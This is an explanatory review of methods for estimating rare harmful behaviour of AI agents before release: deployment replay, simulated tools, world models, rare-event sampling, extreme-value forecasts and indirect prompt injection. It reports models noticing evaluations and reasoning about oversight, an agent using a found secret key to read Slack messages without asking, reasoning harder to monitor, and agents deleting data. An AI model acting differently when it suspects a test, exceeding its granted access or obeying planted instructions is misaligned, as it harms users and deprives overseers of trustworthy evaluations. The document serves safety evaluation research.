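A forecast can go wrong because the new model's users bring different conversations, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the simulated rate for model $X$ on prefixes from model $Y$, and $r(X)$ the real rate for $X$. Then

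$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{different prefixes}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{unrealistic environment}}$$

The two factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below. The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment alone therefore made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low.

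The team suspects the main cause was that its software for sampling responses differed from the real product's, and says it has since fixed this. A developer can look for such problems before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the results with its real traffic.

The small prefix error is encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive versions of the same product, and a model with very different tools could produce a larger error. Williams and colleagues suspect that using only the most recent conversations would have reduced the error.

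### Whether models take a replay for a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, forecasts based on recognisable tests will underestimate how often it misbehaves in deployment. Williams and colleagues showed complete traces to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each trace came from real use or an evaluation. They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about oversight or grading.

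| Source of the traces | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Conventional alignment tests | 99.99–100% | 1.2–26.8% | 62–76% |
| Conventional capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29% |

The copies of GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When they mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model informally or asking for help with schoolwork.

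These figures come from GPT-5.2 continuing its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations whose earlier replies came from its predecessor, and it might notice the difference in style. The classifier also judged each trace by itself, so a model might still be able to tell real and simulated traces apart if it saw them side by side, even though the rates of suspicion were similar.

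### Why one step is not a session

The formula for replay weights situations by $d_0$, how often they occurred with the old agent. The harm that users experience depends on $d_1$, how often they will occur with the new one:

$$V(\pi_1) = \sum_h d_1(h) \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid h)\, g(h,a)$$

Suppose the old coding assistant always copies a folder before deleting it, and the new one skips the copy half the time. In 1% of sessions, each assistant deletes a folder the user still needs. If the developer replays the new assistant at the moment of deletion, the old assistant has already made a copy in every logged prefix, so every mistake looks recoverable. If the developer replays it one step earlier, the new assistant sometimes skips the copy, but the folder has not been deleted yet. A developer relying on step-by-step replay would therefore predict no irrecoverable losses, although the new assistant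 would cause 500 in 100,000 sessions.

Williams and colleagues simulate only the next response because, in preliminary experiments, simulating more did not noticeably improve their estimates. That is plausible for a category like hate, which a grader can often recognise in a single response. In their tests on coding agents, one response can contain hundreds of tool calls, so a simulated response could include both the skipped copy and the deletion. Simulating one response would miss the problem only if a user message came between the two.

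Continuing with the logged user's next message does not solve this. A tianpan.co post, *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation*, describes a team whose new model won only 47% of comparisons with the old one in replayed conversations, although the vendor's evaluations had ranked it clearly higher. When the new model asked a better question, the next logged message did not answer it, and the judge marked the new model down. The post is an anecdote with no published data, but the bias it describes would affect any such replay. A coding assistant that asks permission where its predecessor went ahead would get no answer from the log, and its extra care might make it look less capable.

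### The Replay Gap

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measures how quickly a logged coding session stops being valid when a different model takes over. It concerns routers, programs that choose which of several models handles each step. A developer can test a router cheaply by inserting one model's recorded output into another model's session and assuming that the rest of the session would have been the same.

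To test that assumption, Gonuguntla ran an agent on SWE-bench problems and restarted each session from points 30% and 70% of the way through. For each restart, the harness repeated the agent's earlier commands in a fresh copy of the software environment. The rebuilding was reliable, as 99.99% of the 11,702 repeated commands returned the same success or error code as in the original session. A different model then continued from one copy, while the original model continued from another as a control to measure how much a session changes by chance alone.

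The experiment involved about 900 runs with two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. The share of later actions rewritten is the edit distance between two sessions' remaining commands (the number of commands one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one list into the other) divided by the length of the longer list. A replayed state counts as valid until the first command that differs.

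| Change of model | Later actions rewritten | In controls | Replayed states still valid | In controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large, early | 94% | 67% | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large, late | 75% | 49% | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small, early | 90% | 23% | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small, late | 61% | 16% | 39% | 86% |

After an early change, the next command differed in about three-quarters of sessions, compared with 35% of the small model's controls and 6% of the large model's. Late changes did less damage, probably because the first model had already done much of the work.

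Even at temperature zero, at least 90% of the small model's controls departed from the original session, while the large model's controls stayed much closer to it. The two models were compressed differently, and Gonuguntla attributes the small model's variation to how the server handled its compressed format. A developer who replays even an unchanged agent should therefore run it more than once.

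These measures are strict because they compare commands character by character. Listing a folder with a slightly different option counts as a rewritten action and ends the valid part of the replay. Some of the rewritten actions would not have changed the result.

Switching to the larger model changed the result from failure to success in three branches, and switching to the smaller model changed it from success to failure in two. The result did not change in any of the 359 controls.

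Gonuguntla then tested whether logs could have predicted these results. The prediction for each switch was the outcome of the new model's own complete run on the same problem. It was right 97–100% of the time, but only because almost every run failed. In the five cases where either the prediction or the real result was a success, the prediction was always wrong, missing three successes and predicting two that did not happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five cases.

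Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The models were small, solved only 0–3% of the problems in their original runs, and had a limit of 50 steps. In one set of 30 runs, the larger model ran out of steps before submitting an answer in 24. Agents that usually succeed might reach the same result by different routes, and replay could then predict their outcomes better than their commands. Gonuguntla does not claim to have shown that replay ranks routers wrongly.

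In deployment simulation, the new model writes a fresh response instead of reusing a recorded one. The experiment also does not test this method directly, but it shows how soon such a replay would run out of recorded tool results. When the model is switched early, this usually happens at the first command.

### Simulating the tools

In their test on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate the missing tool results. The original agent was also GPT-5.4, and the new one was GPT-5.5.

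The simulator had four resources. It could read the original session, so an identical command got the same result and an outage in the original could happen again. It had the user's code as it stood at the time, in a sealed container where it could run any command that did not need the network. It could search a database of tool calls and results from other sessions. It also had read-only access to network services, so it could look up what a request would probably have returned.

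To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the real continuation of a session beside a simulated one and asked which was real. When the simulator had none of the extra help, this judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, the error rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. The researchers had tuned the judge's prompt as well as the simulator's over eight rounds, so the result does not come from tuning only the simulator. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at roughly the same rates when simulated on its own sessions as it had in reality.

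The simulator can return a realistic result that is wrong. Suppose the new agent deletes a record from a live database, which the old agent never did. The simulator can't run the command, and read-only access won't show what else depends on that record. It might report that the deletion succeeded, as most deletions do, when the real one would have set off a chain of further deletions. For states that the log never reached, the method relies on the sealed copy containing whatever matters or on similar past calls being a good guide. The original session is also least useful when the new agent takes a very different path.

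OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a later use of the method, in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%.

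In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Such cases show developers what the new agent might do, even if the exact rate is uncertain. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol, although it had fewer flags overall.

The 53% figure warrants caution. The judge picked the simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time, so it was slightly better than chance at telling them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That comparison still includes any tasks where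 a model suspected a test without writing it down.

OpenAI also judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. So some of the reduction could reflect reasoning that is harder to monitor. That is less likely to explain a large drop in plainly destructive actions, because a monitor can recognise many of them without reading the reasoning.

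### Branching a live environment

Another way to get tool results is to restore a sealed copy of a real environment and let the new agent run in it to the end, as Gonuguntla did. The tools then give real results for any state inside the copy, including states the old agent never reached. The developer only has to assume that the copy contains everything relevant, which is reasonable for a code repository with its tests but not for a database that other people are changing.

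*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) uses branching to train coding agents. It restores the state before a chosen step of a session $\tau$, makes the agent take a different action and lets it continue to the end in a new session $\tilde\tau_t$. If $R$ is the final score of a session, the original action gets credit for the difference:

$$\hat A_t = R(\tau) - R(\tilde\tau_t)$$

An evaluator could use the same comparison to test whether a particular action made harm more likely. A single pair of sessions is weak evidence, because chance affects everything after the branch. If one action leads to harm 1% of the time and another 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 1,200 independent pairs for the average difference to be three standard errors from zero.

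The choice of where to branch also matters. The comparison is unbiased if the step is fixed in advance, but *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* notes that choosing steps after seeing the whole session changes how much weight different situations get. For example, a developer who branches only just before known failures will find many cases where another action would have been better, but will miss the sessions where that action would have caused a failure that the original one avoided.

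### Learning a model of the environment

A developer who has neither the environment nor a copy of it can train a model on the log to imitate it. Liu and colleagues built such a "world model", ADWM, for agents based on language models. It turns each observation, such as a web page, into a list of numbers. Given the history and the agent's latest action, it generates the next list by diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps. The new agent reads a translated version of that list and chooses its next action. A separate part of the model predicts the reward at each step, and the new agent's estimated performance is its average total reward over many simulated sessions.

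ADWM generates an entire observation at once, so an early mistake can't spread through the rest of the page as it can when a model writes text token by token. Mistakes can still carry over from one step to the next. The generator favours observations $o_{t+1}$ for which this product is large:

$$\underbrace{p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t)}_{\text{common in the log}} \times \underbrace{p(a_t \mid o_{t+1}, h_t)^{\omega}}_{\text{fits the latest action}} \times \underbrace{C(o_{t+1})^{\eta}}_{\text{fits the new agent's later actions}}$$

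The exponents $\omega$ and $\eta$ control the strength of each influence. The factor $C$ is odd, because a real database's reply does not depend on what the agent will do afterwards. With exact importance weights and full overlap, $C$ would equal 1. It differs from 1 because Liu and colleagues treat the old agent's probabilities as unknown and leave them out, which also keeps the simulation close to logged behaviour. In their tests, removing $C$ lowered the rank correlation between estimated and real performance on a shopping benchmark from 0.90 to 0.30.

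The ADWM experiments used four benchmarks, covering question answering, science experiments, household tasks and shopping. Each agent had five versions, which took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, and the experiments tested whether ADWM could rank them. Its average rank correlation over six comparisons was 0.82, compared with 0.48 for self-normalised reweighting and −0.61 for plain reweighting, which tended to reverse the order.

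Most comparisons had only five points, so the uncertainty is large, with one 95% interval running from −0.91 to 1. The task was also fairly easy, since an evaluator could do well just by noticing that random actions make an agent worse. A good ranking also doesn't imply accurate rate estimates, which a developer needs to decide whether a harm rate is acceptable.

Liu and colleagues tested agents that differed a lot from the one in the log. A new agent that took half its actions at random could be up to $e^{35}$ (about $10^{15}$) times more or less likely than the logged agent to produce a given session. The tests did not include agents whose behaviour lay entirely outside the log.

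The model can predict the results of such behaviour only by treating unfamiliar situations like familiar ones. Ordinary text embeddings can fail to reflect a crucial "not", so Liu and colleagues train their own encoder on the log to learn which differences matter. The encoder can learn this only from differences that affected outcomes in the log. If the old coding assistant never deleted a folder after reading "no backup found", the log contains no example of the result, and the model may predict the same harmless outcome as for a folder with a backup.

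Liu and colleagues suggest using ADWM to rank candidates, then doing a few real runs of the best or most closely matched ones. For an agent that might delete files, those runs would have to happen in a sealed copy of its environment. The ranking could also have already eliminated the safer candidate.

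## Sampling rare failures on purpose

Replay draws requests in the same proportions as users sent them, so a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses appears about once in 100,000 replayed requests. An evaluator can find more failures with the same effort by sampling in a way that produces them more often, then using importance weights to estimate the true rate.

The weights have the same form as when a developer reweights an old log, but the evaluator now chooses the sampler, which sets the probabilities in the denominator. A deployed agent avoids dangerous actions, so its log contains few of them and each gets a large weight, like the deleted backup that counted 500 times. The sampler takes dangerous actions much more often than the evaluated agent would, so each failure it produces gets a small weight. It also runs in a test environment, so its failures don't destroy users' files.

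Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 runs, and a sampler produces a failure in half of its runs while keeping the different kinds of failure in their true proportions. Each failure has a weight of 1/50,000, and 1,000 runs estimate the agent's failure rate to within about 3% (one standard error). Without the sampler, the same precision would take 100 million runs.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of such an estimate into two parts. If $p$ is the true failure rate, $N$ the number of runs and $r$ the share of sampled runs that fail, then

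$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the sampler's mix of failures differs from the agent's. The ideal sampler would produce only failures, in their true proportions. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single run would give $p$ exactly. But the evaluator would need to know $p$ already to build this sampler.

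### Reading the riskiest traces more often

The simplest version, stratified sampling, needs no new runs. A developer sorts logged traces into groups by an easily computed risk score, reads a larger share of the risky group, and weights each trace by the inverse of the share read from its group.

Suppose the coding assistant exposed a password in 100 of its 100,000 sessions, and people have time to read 2,000 traces.

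| Risk score | Sessions | Traces read | Weight of each trace | Sessions with an exposed password | Expected number found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 60 | 30 |
| Low | 98,000 | 1,000 | 98 | 40 | 0.4 |

The score hardly improves the estimate of total failures, even though the 2% of sessions it rates as high-risk contain 60% of them. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, so the standard error is 63 failures, compared with 70 for 2,000 traces picked at random.

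In about two out of three such samples, the readers would find no failures in the low-risk group. The estimate would then be about 60, and the usual formula would give a standard error of only 8, because all the low-risk traces they read would have the same outcome. By the rule of three, the unread low-risk traces could still contain nearly 300 failures.

The standard error is smallest, at 51, when about 1,700 of the 2,000 traces the developer reads come from the low-risk group. Most people with a risk score would do the opposite and read mostly high-risk traces. That helps them find examples of failures, but it gives a poor estimate of the total unless the score misses very few failures.

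If the score had put 99 of the 100 failures in the high-risk group, the even split would give a standard error of 14. But the readers would almost certainly find no failures in the low-risk group in that case too. Finding none in a low-risk sample of this size is therefore weak evidence about whether the score missed one failure or 40.

### Rare requests and rare choices

Stratified sampling can only find failures that are already in the log. To estimate the rate of failures that have not happened yet, an evaluator has to run the agent, and the right method depends on where the rarity comes from. If $d(x)$ is the share of users who send request $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the probability that the agent fails on it, the overall rate is

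$$p = \sum_x d(x)\, Q(x)$$

A failure rate of one in a million could mean that one request in a million always causes the failure, or that every request causes it once in a million tries because of the agent's random choices. Repeating an ordinary request millions of times would reveal the failure only in the second case. In the first, the evaluator has to find a request that causes it.

### Sampling from a less safe copy

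Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied the agent's random choices by repeating the same requests. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around the models' safety training. They took one answer at temperature zero, then 10,000 at temperature 1, and had another model judge which were harmful.

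| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is a share of requests, and most answers to those requests were still harmless. The figure is also sensitive to errors by the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to give at least one on 63% of requests.

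Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made a copy of each model and altered it to give harmful answers more often. They sampled from the copy and weighted each answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the copy's. The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

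Reweighting the text in an old log usually fails because small differences between two models' token probabilities multiply over hundreds of tokens. Angell and colleagues controlled the sampler, so they could limit this by blending the altered copy of the model with the original, or by using the copy to generate only the opening of an answer and the original to finish it. After the switch, the sampler and the original model assign each token the same probability, so the weight stops changing. They then used trial samples to choose the settings that should give the least noisy estimates.

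The comparison with direct sampling provides little evidence about much rarer failures, since a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears on average only once in 10,000 answers. The method produced estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which nobody could check by direct sampling.

Small changes in wording had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 7 million for the original wording and 1 in 700 for the worst rewrite. An accurate estimate for one wording therefore doesn't reliably predict how often the model will fail when many people make the same request in their own words.

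### Failures as rare as one in a billion

Iterative Unalignment, which Yang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, trains the sampler by adjusting a copy of the model to make a chosen event more common. It penalises the copy for drifting too far from the original, and increases the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

A separate signal, which only has to guide training toward the failure, is used in place of examples of the failure itself. Those examples would be hard to collect when the failure happens once in a billion runs. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command.

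Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 outputs of 50 tokens each for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. With training included, the average saving for events in this range was more than 800-fold at each output length and accuracy level they reported.

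These results come from two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with outputs of at most 50 tokens. Most of the events were the appearance of a given word. Yang and colleagues chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities from the model's own next-word probabilities, which gave them reliable answers to test against.

The savings were much smaller for compound events. After accounting for training, the best saving was 35-fold when three given words had to appear in a set order and 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For the most common compound events, training used far more than it saved. This matters for agents because their worst failures often require several things to go wrong in one session.

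An evaluator can also keep the original model and change only how much sampling each partial answer gets. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) pause many answers at set points and group them by how likely they seem to end in failure. Groups that seem more likely to fail get more continuations, and the members of each group share its total weight.

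For example, suppose 2 of 100 half-written answers look dangerous. The evaluator copies them to make 50, which together carry 2% of the weight, and keeps 50 of the other 98, which carry the remaining 98%. If 5 of the 50 dangerous-looking answers end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 10% of 2%, or 0.2%. The estimate is right on average however the evaluator groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it noisier. In a test on toxic stories with a true rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best grouping was roughly twice as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was about a fifth as efficient.

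### Forecasting the worst request

Rare requests call for different methods. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the failure probability $Q(x)$ of each request $x$ in a small test set and extrapolate to a larger number of requests. Let $Q_n$ be the failure probability that only one request in $n$ reaches. The most dangerous of $n$ requests should then fail with probability roughly $Q_n$. With 900 test requests, the developer can estimate $Q_{100}$ directly but not $Q_{90{,}000}$.

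Jones and colleagues first convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln Q)$, which can take any value and rises with $Q$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three standard distributions under fairly general conditions. They assume that the scores lead to the one called the Gumbel distribution. If its location is $m$ and its scale is $s$, the chance of exceeding a high score $\psi$ is

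$$1 - \exp\!\big(-e^{-(\psi - m)/s}\big) \approx e^{-(\psi-m)/s}$$

The highest scores of individual requests fall off at the same exponential rate, so the same formula describes them, with a suitable value of $m$. Setting the chance to $1/n$ gives the score that one request in $n$ exceeds, and undoing the conversion gives the forecast:

$$\psi_n = m + s \ln n \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\ln Q_n = e^{-m}\, n^{-s}$$

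Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore divides $-\ln Q_n$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests fails with probability $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 requests and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. A deployment of 100,000 requests would then be expected to include one that fails one time in ten, even though the worst request in testing failed only one time in 10,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.

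They tested the forecasts on Claude models, using requests that another model wrote to draw out dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

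The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them had errors below one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Many of these larger errors probably concern probabilities too small to matter, because the average absolute error was below 0.02. In most of these tests, the "failure" was one exact harmful sentence, whose probability can be calculated without sampling.

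The forecast assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change what they ask or attackers who adapt to the model. Even without such changes, the forecast works only if the highest test scores reflect whatever causes failures in deployment. Suppose one request in 50,000 involves an unusual file system on which the coding assistant always deletes the wrong folder. A deployment with 90,000 requests would contain about two of these, but a test set of 900 has a 98% chance of containing none, so the line through its ten highest scores would reflect other problems.

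Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast, using 30% of their rewritten requests to predict the worst of the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request in the 70% was a rewording of one they had already measured.

An evaluator can also search for the dangerous requests. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied very small models that always choose the most probable next token, so whether an event occurs depends only on the input. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, methods that search through possible texts often found no input that triggered the event and returned an estimate of zero.

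Common ways of scoring estimates handle such zeros badly. If the true rate is one in a million, squared error gives zero a better score than an estimate of three in a million. On a logarithmic scale, the error for an estimate of zero is infinite. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite and lets the evaluator decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Which method scored best depended on that weighting. Their method, which searches the model's internal activations instead of texts, often did best when both kinds of error counted about equally. A method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A developer deciding whether to release an agent would usually prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

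### Models seen only from outside

Most of these methods need a model's weights or its internal probabilities, which outside auditors rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only prompts and replies. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and ranks the replies by how bad they are. It keeps the prompts that produced the worst 10%, makes small changes to them, and accepts a change only if the new reply is at least as bad as the cut-off. It repeats these steps until enough replies pass the final threshold.

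If reaching the last stage takes $k$ such cuts, and a share $f$ of the replies there pass the threshold, the estimated probability is

$$\hat p = 0.1^k \times f$$

In a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, a reply counted as a failure if it had at least 20,000 tokens. The cut-offs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and about a third of the final replies reached 20,000. The estimated failure rate was about $0.001 \times 0.335$, or 3.4 in 10,000. This estimate used 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one failure.

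Eshra and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ten open-weight models, some of them for repetitive text as well. Length and repetition suit this method because a reply can be partly bad, which helps guide the search. For a failure such as deleting a database, the search has no such guidance unless the evaluator can devise a measure of how close the agent came to doing it.

Eshra and colleagues used a second language model to build an artificial distribution of token sequences, and drew their prompts from it. Replacing that second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of deployment rates. Estimating a deployment rate would require a distribution that resembles real requests, and a log is the obvious source.

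### A way of failing that the sampler misses

All of these methods require the evaluator to define the failure in advance. A sampler trained to produce exposed passwords will mostly produce those, so it is less likely than an open-ended audit like OpenAI's to find a new type of misbehaviour.

Importance-sampled estimates also depend on the grader. The weights return the grader's false alarms to their natural frequency along with the real failures, so the result is a precise estimate of how often the grader would flag the agent, rather than how often the agent actually fails. Sampling this way still gives people far more real failures to check, because these could make up half of a good sampler's runs.

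The hardest requirement is that the sampler must reach every way of failing. Suppose the coding assistant destroys data in 10 of every million sessions, by deleting a folder in 2 and overwriting files while copying in 8. The evaluator thinks only of deletion and builds a sampler that deletes a folder in half of its runs and halves the probability of everything else.

| Way of losing data | True rate per million | Sampler's rate per million | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 runs |
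|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a folder | 2 | 500,000 | 0.000004 | 500 |
| Overwrites files | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.004 |

In 996 of 1,000 such experiments, no run overwrites any files. The estimate is then about 2 per million, with a calculated standard error of 0.06, although the true rate is 10. The usual checks don't reveal the error either. The weights average about 1, the effective sample size is about 500 out of 1,000, and all the observed failures have the same weight.

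The estimator is still unbiased. In the other four experiments, a single overwritten file has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 2,000 per million. The true standard error is 126 per million, about 2,000 times the calculated one. But an evaluator who runs one experiment will almost certainly see the low estimate and the small calculated error. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that, with their method, the effective sample size can stay high while the sampler misses ways of failing that have not appeared in any run.

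Liu and colleagues measured a milder case by widening the definition of a toxic story after collecting their samples. The true rate under the widest definition was 2.9 in 10,000. Two methods built to find the original kind of failure, including the one by Angell and colleagues, produced estimates of about 1.2 in 10,000. Liu and colleagues' own method produced estimates between 2.9 and 3.3 in 10,000, because its samples came from the original model and still included many stories outside the first definition.

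Sampling too widely is therefore safer than sampling too narrowly. A sampler that favours every command that changes files will produce many harmless runs, so the evaluator will need more runs, but they will include both deletion and overwriting. The evaluator can also check that the sampler reproduces each kind of failure already known from logs and incident reports. This check would catch an omission like the one in the example only if someone had reported an overwritten file.

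### Long sessions with tools

Researchers have mostly tried these methods on single replies. Angell and colleagues propose a formula for conversations in which a model plays the user. The formula multiplies the weights from each turn, but they did not test it. The effective sample size would shrink with every turn, as it does with an old log. An evaluator could reduce this loss by using the altered agent only at a few decisive steps, provided they know which steps those are.

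A sampler for agents also has to run in a sealed environment or with simulated tools, because a less safe copy of a coding assistant, for example, will try to destroy data. The estimate then describes that setup, and the sampler can't find harms that can't occur in it.

Liu and colleagues' approach would avoid multiplying weights, because the original agent takes every step. But the evaluator would have to copy a promising session's files, running programs and open connections 50 times to continue it in 50 different ways, which is rarely possible with a live service.

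Checking the results would be harder still. Yang and colleagues calculated that measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% by direct sampling takes about 100 billion runs. They avoided sampling that many runs by computing the probability of a word at each step, but nobody has a comparable shortcut for the probability that an agent deletes a database after an hour of work.

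## Attackers and users who respond to the agent

Reweighting, replay and rare-failure sampling all assume that the requests an agent receives don't depend on the agent. This is often nearly true for an ordinary user with a bug to fix, but attackers look for inputs that make a particular agent misbehave. Failures such as deleting a database can happen without an attacker, but an attacker who finds the right input can trigger even a one-in-a-million failure repeatedly.

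Some attackers use the agent directly. Others use indirect prompt injection. They hide instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a code repository, hoping it will obey them.

Suppose the coding assistant encountered ten planted instructions in its 100,000 sessions and followed none of them. This would be weak evidence that the assistant resists attacks, for three reasons, each undermining a different statistical assumption.

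Attackers choose their inputs after seeing how the agent behaves, so the inputs depend on the policy. In the probability of a trace, $d$ (the requests) and $e$ (what tools and users return) then differ between the old agent and its successor. The correct weight for a trace becomes

$$\frac{d_{\pi_1}(x)}{d_{\pi_0}(x)} \times \prod_t \frac{e_{\pi_1}(y_t \mid h_t, a_t)}{e_{\pi_0}(y_t \mid h_t, a_t)} \times \prod_t \frac{\pi_1(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

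The last factor is the ordinary importance weight, which a developer can calculate from the two models. The others no longer cancel, and they depend on what attackers will do next year. An attack that nobody has invented yet has zero probability in the log, so the log has no record of it and its weight is undefined. Actions that the old agent never took raise a similar problem, but a developer can run the new agent to see how often it takes them, which isn't possible with next year's attackers.

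Attackers also repeat and share attacks that work, so one success makes the next more likely. This violates the rule of three's assumption that sessions are independent. Logs can show no successful attacks for millions of sessions before somebody finds one that works.

Finally, the number of attackers grows with what the agent can access. A thief has very little to gain from an assistant confined to hobby projects, but one with access to payment accounts is worth some effort. When an agent's access expands, past traffic therefore stops being representative of future traffic, which extreme-value forecasts also require it to be.

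### Three quantities

People often use "attack rate" for three different things: how often attacks occur, how often an attempted attack succeeds, and how often the best available attack succeeds. Let $F$ be the share of sessions that contain an attack, $A(x)$ the share of attacks that use input $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the agent does what $x$ asks. If each session contains at most one attack, the rate of harm from attacks is

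$$H = F \times S, \qquad S = \sum_x A(x)\,Q(x), \qquad S^* = \max_x Q(x)$$

Of these, only $Q$ describes the agent alone. $F$ and $A$ describe the attackers, and $S$ depends on both the agent and the attackers. The best attack's success rate, $S^*$, depends on the agent and on which attacks people have discovered.

Suppose one kind of planted instruction makes the coding assistant delete files half the time, and every other kind always fails. At first, few attackers know which kind works. A year later, there are ten times as many attacks, and more attackers know which kind works.

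| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in 100,000 sessions ($F$) | 10 | 100 |
| Share of attacks using the one that works | 2% | 20% |
| Success rate of an average attack ($S$) | 1% | 10% |
| Success rate of the best attack ($S^*$) | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks in 100,000 sessions ($H$) | 0.1 | 10 |

The harm rate rises a hundredfold in the second year, although the assistant responds to every input exactly as before. A log of 100,000 sessions from the first year has a 90% chance of containing no successful attack. If it contains none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 100,000, which is less than a third of the second year's rate.

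The log gives little information about $S$ either. Ten failed attacks are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% for the first year's mix of attacks, and they provide no information about attacks outside that mix.

### How far the average is from the best

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions that would make one of 13 models take a harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

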